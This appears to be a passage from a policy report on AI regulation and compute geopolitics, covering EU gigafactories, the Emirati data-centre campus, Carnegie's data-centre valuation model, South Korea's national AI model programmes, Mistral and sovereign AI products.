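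Some critics want regulation but don't trust AI companies to write the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) also supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. A limit on the pace of development could preserve the leader's position even if it applied to every developer.

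The limit could also make competition easier. If slower progress cut the fixed cost in the break-even model from $15 billion to $12 billion a year, the market could support

60 ÷ 12 = 5

developers instead of four. Or the existing four could keep the savings as profit. The effect on Anthropic is uncertain too, because it needs rapid growth in revenue to pay for the compute it has already ordered. Slower growth would be an expensive way to gain an advantage.

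The measures against foreign competitors are the part of Amodei's plan that most clearly helps Anthropic. He wants to combine domestic rules with strong chip controls, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres and action against distillation. Without these measures, Chinese developers, already only months behind, could keep advancing while American ones waited. The measures would also protect Anthropic's revenue from some of its cheapest competitors. That benefit doesn't prove that the security argument is false, because a rule can serve both national security and a company's profits.

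Who enforces the law may matter as much as who proposed it. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. It suggests paying them from a common fund and assigning some at random, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue. The framework also says Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. If Anthropic backed a bill without these safeguards, that would be a better reason for suspicion than the fixed costs Sacks complains about.

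Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. One academic quoted by Stanton expects President Trump to veto any such law, while another thinks some Republicans may support one. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, but think a federal standard and closer ties with Europe are now possible.

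## Europe's gigafactories and the Emirates' data centres

Besides regulating AI models, governments can try to host the computers that run them. The European Union plans to support seven large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. The United Arab Emirates offers American companies land, power and quick approval, and gets American chips in return. By early December 2026, the deadline for bids to build the European sites had just passed, while the Emirates had finished the first two buildings of its data-centre campus.

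### From four gigafactories to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactory plan in February 2025, with €20 billion for four sites. By June, the Commission was planning up to five sites and had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The EU needed a new law before it could support the sites, and adopted one at the beginning of 2026. It later raised the number of sites to seven because of the strong early interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

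The Commission asked for bids on 30 July 2026, 17 months after the announcement. Each site must hold at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI compute.

Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, the Commission had received no bids, and it moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because bidders often wait until the last days and several groups were openly preparing bids. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies planned to divide one gigafactory between sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden,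 according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Portugal was offering up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). As of July, the Commission was not expected to choose winners before early 2027, according to 3CatInfo's *Convocatòria per crear 7 gigafactories europees d'IA* (2026), and the later deadline may delay the decision further.

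### Public money as a guaranteed customer

The seven sites should cost about €30 billion, of which private investors would provide €20 billion. The EU and its member states will provide the other €10 billion by promising to buy computing time once a site is running, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The companies must therefore raise the construction money themselves, but lenders will know that part of the revenue is certain.

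The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on a budget for the years after 2027 that it has yet to adopt. With the states' matching contributions, the total is

(€1 billion + €4 billion) × 2 = €10 billion,

but only the first €1 billion and its match, about €2 billion, has a budget behind it.

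The Commission estimates that each site will need at least €4–5 billion, which looks low. At the prices in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, 100,000 chips would cost about $4.2 billion and their buildings about $2.5 billion, or nearly €6 billion in total. Seven such sites would cost a little over €40 billion. The biggest American technology companies plan to spend $670 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the official €30 billion in about 19 days.

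The chips will be American, and many of the customers may be too, because the tender allows hyperscalers to act as main customers and exempts the services they run from some of its conditions on European sovereignty. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must explain how they will attract more European ones over time. Open Future points out that the companies best able to make a gigafactory profitable are probably those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also questions whether European developers will need computing on this scale. With compute as scarce as it was in 2026, a finished gigafactory would probably find customers, though perhaps not European ones.

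### The Emirati campus

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named the Emirati company G42 as leader of a consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion. G42's partners in the project are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

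On 8 December 2026 Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus, 4 per cent of its planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was just entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

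The Emirates has needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023. To get them, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips into the country each year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. That November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 itself of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, with conditions on security and reporting. At the 2.1 kilowatts per chip in Epoch AI's design, these would fill

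35,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 74 MW,

a little over a third of the first two buildings. For the rest, G42 would need more licences or American tenants with chips of their own.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the first gigawatt, once finished, could connect every government agency and business in the Emirates to the most advanced models. Under the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies can rent very little of this capacity without an American licence. G42 may own the buildings, but the US government decides how many chips go into them and can exclude some customers.

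### The war with Iran

War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that American troops use.

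Construction continued after state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But the Straits Times article, a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says the government is changing the design. It will probably finish the first phase at the current site and spread the rest around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, mountain sites for the most sensitive data, drone interceptors and blast-resistant concrete. G42 says work is going as planned.

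Fibre between the sites would add little to the cost, as the ten-gigawatt design showed, but protecting many sites from missiles could add a great deal. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost of that protection. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main shipping route, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of compute.

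### Carnegie's model of a 100-megawatt data centre

The two projects differ greatly in speed. In a Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to put a price on such differences. They calculated what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the Emirates, Britain and the United States, assuming that a hyperscaler would own it and fill it with Nvidia's GB200 chips.

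For each country, they estimated the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and tax, and the time until the first chips run. They added up twelve years of cash flow and the value of the business at the end of that period, discounting future money by about 6 per cent a year.

Revenue comes from renting out the chips. Each earns $10 an hour at first and is in use 70 per cent of the time:

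$10 × 730 hours × 0.7 ≈ $5,100 a month.

The study estimates a full data centre's revenue at nearly $200 million a month, which implies that the centre has about 39,000 chips. Rental prices then fall as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the centre's chips every four years.

On these assumptions an American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. The study compares what different setbacks would take away:

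| Change to the American data centre | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

The 6 per cent discount rate accounts for almost the whole cost of a year's delay:

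$10 billion − $10 billion/1.06 ≈ $566 million.

If investors demanded 10 per cent, a year's delay would cost about 9 per cent of the value instead of 5.5. (The three-month figure is more than a quarter of the one-year figure because the model discounts in whole years, which makes short delays come out unevenly.)

The estimate probably understates AI developers' incentive to hurry. A company that gets its chips earlier can train a better model before its rivals and win their customers. The study discusses this advantage, but its revenue figures come only from chip rental prices.

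The cost of electricity matters less than many governments assume. A constant load of 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which at an assumed $70 each would cost $61 million, less than 3 per cent of the first full year's revenue. Cheap land and labour don't reduce the total cost much either, because computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the initial investment and costs much the same everywhere.

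### From 22 months to 42

The study's main measure is time to power, the time from a data centre's approval to its first running chips:

| Country | Time to power |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, before the war | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

The American figure averages the times for projects with their own generators and projects that rely on the grid. In Epoch AI's data, the first group took 13 months on average and the second took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues for the grid have grown and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects. Without that adjustment, the American average would be 19 months, which would put the United States ahead of the Emirates. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but both lead Germany by much more than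 the five-month adjustment.

Germany's 18-month lag behind the United States reduces a data centre's value by about 8 per cent. The United States' two-month lag behind the Emirates reduces it by only about 1 per cent, yet the Emirates is 3.5 per cent ahead overall. Most of the Emirates' lead therefore probably comes from something other than speed, such as tax.

Small changes can reorder the countries. A year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The war could do the same to the Emirates:

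| Assumptions | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a share of the investment per year | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Even the long-war scenario may be too mild. The study cites one estimate that the price of insurance in the Gulf rose to 5 per cent of the amount covered after the fighting began. Few owners would insure a whole data centre at that price, and those who did not would bear the risk themselves.

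The study also reports moderate-to-low confidence in its timelines outside the United States, and its estimate for India's grid rests mainly on two projects. The timelines leave out early work on land and planning permission, which could be slowest in the countries that already do badly. The model assumes the same revenue everywhere and omits export licences, which G42 needs to fill its buildings.

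A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train frontier models. The informal estimate for a 2026 frontier model assumed 300 megawatts for three months, so this data centre would need nine months. Sites of a gigawatt or more depend more heavily on the grid because on-site generators are hard to use at that scale. Countries could therefore rank differently for frontier training.

### What governments can speed up

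Connecting to the grid causes most of the delay, and governments have several ways to shorten it. Texas lets new power plants connect before transmission upgrades are finished, and reduces the plants' output when the lines are full. It connects them in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the United States. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay for their place in the queue. France has prepared 12 sites that already have land permits, and four more near power stations where a connection could be almost immediate. The Emirates can order its state-owned utilities to give AI priority.

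Developers can also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which saves a year or more. But turbines pollute, cost more to run than a grid connection and have become scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

The gigafactory programme addresses a different problem by reducing the financial risk of building in Europe, but hyperscalers already have plenty of money for profitable sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the programme's long selection process to produce data centres much more slowly than private companies would. The EU's purchases could still help a European company that can't borrow as cheaply as Microsoft. This case is outside the model, in which a hyperscaler owns the site.

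### Europe's plan beside one American campus

| Date | The seven gigafactories | One American campus |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 76 expressions of interest | Stargate in Abilene, Texas, receives its first chips |
| December 2025 | Commission still preparing the call for bids | Abilene runs about 100,000 GB200 chips |
| December 2026 | Deadline for bids | Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing power of about 1.15 million H100s |

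By the end of 2025, Abilene was already running as many chips as a gigafactory must hold. If the Commission chooses the winners in early 2027 and they take 24 to 42 months to start operating, the European sites will open between early 2029 and the second half of 2030.

Together they would have at least 700,000 chips. If each were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, like Nvidia's current B300, the total would be

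700,000 × 2.5 = 1.75 million H100-equivalents.

The whole programme would then have about one and a half times the computing power Colossus 2 has today, but at least two years later. Newer chips would raise the European total, but American companies will buy them too. The gigafactories would draw roughly 1.9 gigawatts including cooling, about as much as the 1.8-gigawatt campus Crusoe plans in Wyoming.

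Private projects will probably matter more to Europe than the gigafactories. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, counts existing and announced sites of 10 megawatts or more. It forecasts that their capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. The seven gigafactories would make up less than a tenth of that capacity. Companies may never build some of the announced projects. Even if they build most of them, Europe's share of the world's compute would stay at roughly 5 per cent because other regions are adding compute too.

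### New locations, same suppliers

Faster permits and grid connections could change that share. Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise it to 15 per cent by 2031 and lower the American share by about nine percentage points, from just under 70. China would lose about one and a half points. Treating Europe as one country and leaving out the rest of the world, the concentration index for the location of compute would fall from

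69² + 15² + 5² ≈ 5,010

to

60² + 13.5² + 15² ≈ 4,010.

That is a large fall, but the ownership index wouldn't change if the same companies owned the chips. Europe 2031 predicts that chip factories will be working near their limits, so a chip installed in Europe is one that another region doesn't get. The Emirates has gone further, because G42 leads its campus and an Emirati fund, MGX, is backing a data-centre venture in France worth more than $30 billion. Europe and the Emirates still depend on the same few chip suppliers.

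Hosting a data centre gives a government some power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the government can tax the centre, inspect it, and require it to keep data in the country or work with local partners. They argue that a country with even a few per cent of the world's compute could hurt others by threatening to switch that compute off. But the host doesn't control the models that run there. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, a nearby data centre would not have kept the model available to European customers.

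### Opposition in American towns

The United States builds data centres quickly partly because developers can choose among thousands of places. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warned in June that this freedom was under threat. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma had proposed bills to block new data centres, and some members of Congress wanted a national moratorium.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, nearly all of which went against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

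These votes show strong feeling in the places that held them, but opponents are most likely to force a vote where they already have strong support. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so a company that loses in one can usually try another. If local opposition delayed one project in ten by a year, the average cost would be $55 million per data centre, at Carnegie's estimate of $550 million per delay. That is too little to send many of them abroad. A ban in a large state such as Virginia would do more harm, though Texas or Ohio would probably gain most of the displaced projects.

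Local opposition is a problem in Europe too. In November, Catalonia's government gave final planning approval to the site of Spain's gigafactory bid, at Móra la Nova, despite local anger about its effect on the environment (Castaño, 2026, *Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial*). Gulf governments can overrule such opposition, which may make the region more attractive if resistance spreads in democracies and the war ends.

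Only a long national moratorium would be likely to push much of the American expansion overseas, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think Congress is unlikely to pass one. If it did, Canada, Finland and the Emirates would have the most to gain, and most of the companies looking for land there would be hyperscalers that had planned to build in the United States.

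## South Korea and Mistral: attempts at national models

A country can host large data centres and still have no AI developer of its own. South Korea has tried to produce one by running a competition among its companies. France has Mistral, a private company in which the state holds a stake. By late 2026 both countries had companies training their own models, but neither had a frontier developer.

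### A competition with five places

The Korean government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the government wanted a model at least 95 per cent as good as the world's best. It planned to start with five teams and remove one about every six months until two were left. Fifteen consortia applied, and the government chose Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the AI business of the games company NC, and the start-up Upstage.

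Kan, Wang and Patel's *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026) describes the government's support for the five teams in the first round. The government rented chips with the computing power of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news and broadcasts, for all five to share. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the budget for the whole competition at about $350 million. The government had spent 200 billion won (about $150 million) by September 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026).

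The first round ended in January 2026 with two teams eliminated instead of one. NC AI came last. The government also disqualified Naver Cloud because its model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen models. The rules hadn't made clear which foreign components a team could use, and Naver said it could replace the Qwen components at any time. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, won the open place in an extra contest.

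### How the best-scoring model lost

Motif went out in the second round, in August, although its model had the highest benchmark score. The government published the full results after Motif asked for them, and Kim (2026) set them out in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*:

| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
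|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was worth only 2.5 points in the total. Tests by a Korean government agency counted for the other 15, and Motif came last on them, though by less than a point.

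The user tests decided the result. Without them, Upstage would have scored 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated. The testers, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, knew whose model they were using, which Motif argues favoured famous companies. Kan and colleagues accept that Motif may have tuned its model to do well on benchmarks, but find it baffling that the model finished last. They also heard that the expert judges worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, an odd objection, since the competition requires every team to publish its work.

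On the August version of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus led with 63 points, followed by Fable 5 with 62 and GPT-5.6 with 61, according to mt.co.kr's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif had 75 per cent of the leader's score, and the three surviving teams had between 49 and 59 per cent. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so newer scores aren't comparable with the August ones. On the October version, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and the best closed model 58. This put Moonshot at 95 per cent of the leader's score, the level South Korea had set as its target.

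Motif still built a good model cheaply. Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China at the time, ahead of those from Nvidia and the well-funded American start-up Thinking Machines. They estimate that its compute cost about $15 million, including experiments. Motif had raised $17 million in total and had 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Now that it has lost state support, Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips.

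### A second project, with ten times the chips

By the autumn the government had decided that dividing chips among competitors would never produce a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project, which private companies would match. The competition continues, with a greater focus on models for particular industries. Its three remaining teams are due to be cut to two in February 2027. The government also plans to choose the companies for the frontier project around the same time, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

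Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, gives the amount for a top-tier model as 4.6 trillion won. The difference is probably only rounding, because the two main items in 서 (2026), *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, add up to

3.85 trillion (chips) + 0.8 trillion (data) = 4.65 trillion won.

The data budget should buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality text at nearly $600 per million tokens. That is about sixty times what Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro's output.

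The chip money should buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia's published figures make each one roughly eight times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so together they would match about 80,000 H100s. That is almost the same as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Like Horinger, they would have enough computing power to pretrain a model like Kimi K3, but too little for a 2026 frontier model.

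The government's stated aim fits these numbers. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, called it unrealistic to compete as equals with America's richest companies, and said South Korea could aim for a model close to China's best (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Chinese developers will have advanced further by the time the project produces results, but the project will also be able to copy their newer methods.

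Choosing who gets the money may be harder than raising it. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that he first considered giving the project to the competition's two winners. But each would then have received at least 10,000 chips instead of about 1,000, which looked like favouritism. The state will therefore hold an open call and take shares in the project instead of paying grants. Park Jeong-ha, a member of parliament, put the total at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private, and warned that a company with so much capital could gain a monopoly (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

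Some experts doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to ignore the competition's models if the frontier project succeeds (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government has set aside 250 billion won for public chatbots and agents built on Korean models, enough for about 10 million users a day. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist quoted by 김, would prefer the state to buy commercial services, because start-ups need a first customer before they can win others.

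Adding data centres is much easier for South Korea. In July, its companies announced $919 billion of investment to build 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. SK Group alone has committed to 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems, enough for hundreds of thousands of chips. The frontier project will get 10,000 of the same chips. Kan and colleagues expect much of the new capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

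### Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, began as a private company in 2023 and was not selected through a government contest. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. Samsung, South Korea's biggest company, led the round, and public investors took part, including the French state bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The round was about 200 times as large as the total Motif has ever raised.

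Mistral says it has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Financial Times* in February that annualised revenue had passed $400 million. Moonshot earns more than twice that, and Anthropic's annualised revenue in August was over 160 times as high. In the winter of 2025–26, the French armed forces signed a framework agreement that lets them use Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

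The company is also building its own computing capacity. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips:

13,800 × 2.5 ≈ 34,500 H100-equivalents.

Anthropic had access to at least a million at the end of 2025.

Mistral's models are harder to rank than the Korean ones. *Mistral Small 4 Review 2026*, a blog post, gives Small 4 28 points on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. Small 4 uses only 6.5 billion parameters per token, so its score is weak evidence of how the company's larger models perform. But if Motif 3 was the best open model from outside China in August, every open Mistral model at that time scored below Motif 3's 47 points. Mistral has far more money and customers than Motif, so a low benchmark score evidently doesn't stop a company from selling to buyers who want control over their data and systems.

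Some Europeans question whether Mistral is the right company to support. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their developers disclose, argued in April that Mistral publishes its models' weights but not their training data, and that it draws attention away from fully open projects such as Apertus, a public Swiss model.

### What the money buys

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. At that rate it would get through these budgets quickly:

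| Budget | Amount | Anthropic would spend it in |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for Motif 3 | $15 million | 3 hours |
| South Korea's competition | $350 million | 3 days |
| Mistral's September funding, at $1.15 to the euro | $3.5 billion | 1 month |
| South Korea's frontier project, public money | $3.5 billion | 1 month |
| The same with 11 trillion won of private money | $11.9 billion | 3½ months |

None of these sums is enough to pay for a place at the frontier. Even the largest is a one-time payment, while a developer needs the money every year. South Korea would at least own its chips, which last several years. Based on the earlier break-even model, a small market would probably need a permanent subsidy larger than its own spending on AI.

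A good model in the national language costs much less to build than a frontier model. SK Telecom did best on the Korean-language part of the government agency's tests, with a budget that was tiny by a frontier developer's standards. But those tests compared the Korean teams only with one another, so they don't show that any of these models is a better choice for Korean users than Claude or GPT.

National models probably add little bargaining power so far. A government can threaten to stop buying American AI only if its alternative is nearly as good. South Korea gets much more leverage from the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make.

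The most convincing reason to fund a national model is to have a fallback. A model running on domestic computers would have kept working in June, when the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models. Yet any country with enough chips can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better than anything South Korea or Mistral has published. A domestic team adds protection in case Chinese developers stop releasing their weights. For that purpose, the team matters more than its current model, because it has to be able to train the next one. By this reasoning, South Korea was wrong to drop Motif.

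### What American companies sell as sovereignty

Many governments buy "sovereign AI" from abroad instead. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined what the American companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business offer under that name. They worked from public documents, mainly the companies' own announcements, and counted only projects that met set criteria, such as clusters of Nvidia chips that Nvidia or its partners called "AI factories". They found AI factories in 25 countries, as well as 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments.

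Their main finding is that these products often increase a customer's control over where its data is and whose law applies, but leave it dependent on the same suppliers:

| Product | What the customer gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Its own encryption keys, kept outside Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, which owns and runs the cloud under American law |
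| S3NS and Bleu in France | A French operator and protection under European law | Google's technology for S3NS, Microsoft's for Bleu |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | A separate system with staff who live in the EU | Amazon, which owns it |
| Clouds cut off from the internet | Service that can continue if the supplier disconnects | The supplier's technology |
| Nvidia AI factories | Local ownership, and the freedom to train its own models | Nvidia's chips and software |
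| OpenAI for Countries | ChatGPT adapted to local needs, with data kept at home | OpenAI's models, which it can't inspect or alter |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that those services are still subject to American law. A supplier can also change its plans without a government order, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

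These differences would matter a great deal in another cut-off, because an Nvidia AI factory running a downloaded model would keep working until its chips wore out, while an OpenAI customer could lose access to the model the same day.

The report covers only the best-known products of five companies and relies on company announcements, which may differ from the contracts. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the authors advises Google. The main finding is unwelcome to all four companies, so the funding gives less reason to question it than to question the report's advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers.

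Meinhardt and colleagues looked at a range of smaller companies outside the United States, including Sarvam in India and Sovereign Australia AI, and found that all relied on foreign chips, clouds or models. South Korea's ban on foreign components in its models was unusually strict, but its teams also trained on Nvidia chips.

### Must a country have its own developer?

Kan and colleagues expect American companies to restrict their best models further, and perhaps to stop selling direct access to them. They don't consider open models a permanent solution, because licences are getting stricter and developers may stop publishing their models. They argue that only a country that trains its own model on its own chips is safe from losing access.

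These national models still depend on Nvidia's chips. Korean designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI remain well behind, although Upstage won credit in the competition for running its model on FuriosaAI's chips. But losing access to new chips does damage more slowly than losing access to a hosted model, which a country can no longer use as soon as it is refused. A country refused new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind over several years.

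The opposing camp thinks full independence is impossible and wants countries to manage their dependence. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute expects frontier development to stay with a few organisations and warns against treating reliance on partners as a threat. In *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), the World Economic Forum recommends that countries invest in their strengths and rely on trusted partners for the rest. Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, lists eight things a country needs for AI sovereignty, including reliable electricity, good internet access and a population with digital skills. A government that spent everything on a model would fail to provide most of them. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open models because customers can adapt them and choose where to run them.

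Using several suppliers protects a country only if they answer to different governments. A ministry with contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies, would also need a Chinese model or one from a company like Mistral. The US government has noticed the demand and now promotes "sovereign AI" built with American technology. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes this as sovereignty on American terms, offered to countries trying to depend less on the United States.

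The two camps disagree less about a middle-sized country's next step than their language suggests. A small team that can train a decent model costs tens of millions of dollars a year, which is cheap insurance, and people can still buy Claude in the meantime. The camps mainly disagree about spending billions on something like South Korea's frontier project. That spending makes sense if open Chinese models are likely to disappear or become unacceptable for security reasons. If Chinese developers keep releasing them, the money would probably do more good helping companies and public services use them.

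### Pooling between countries

Middle-sized countries could share the cost. If ten of them each put in as much as South Korea's 4.7 trillion won, they would have about $35 billion, nearly what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its recent rate.

Existing joint projects are tiny. About 20 European companies, universities and computing centres are building open models for Europe's languages through OpenEuroLLM, which has a budget of €37.4 million, roughly what Anthropic spends in nine hours. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, started with about $550,000 and adapted a model from Meta. Companies have gone further than governments in joining forces across borders. Canada's Cohere agreed this year to take over Aleph Alpha, a German developer, to offer an alternative to the largest American companies, and Mistral now has shareholders from Europe, Asia and North America.

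Unlike partners in a joint data centre or aircraft, countries that build a model together can each keep a complete copy of the weights, so none can take the finished model away from the others. They could still disagree over which company builds it, which South Korea has found difficult to decide even within one country. They would also have to agree on where to put the chips, and the United States would have a say in that choice through its export licences.
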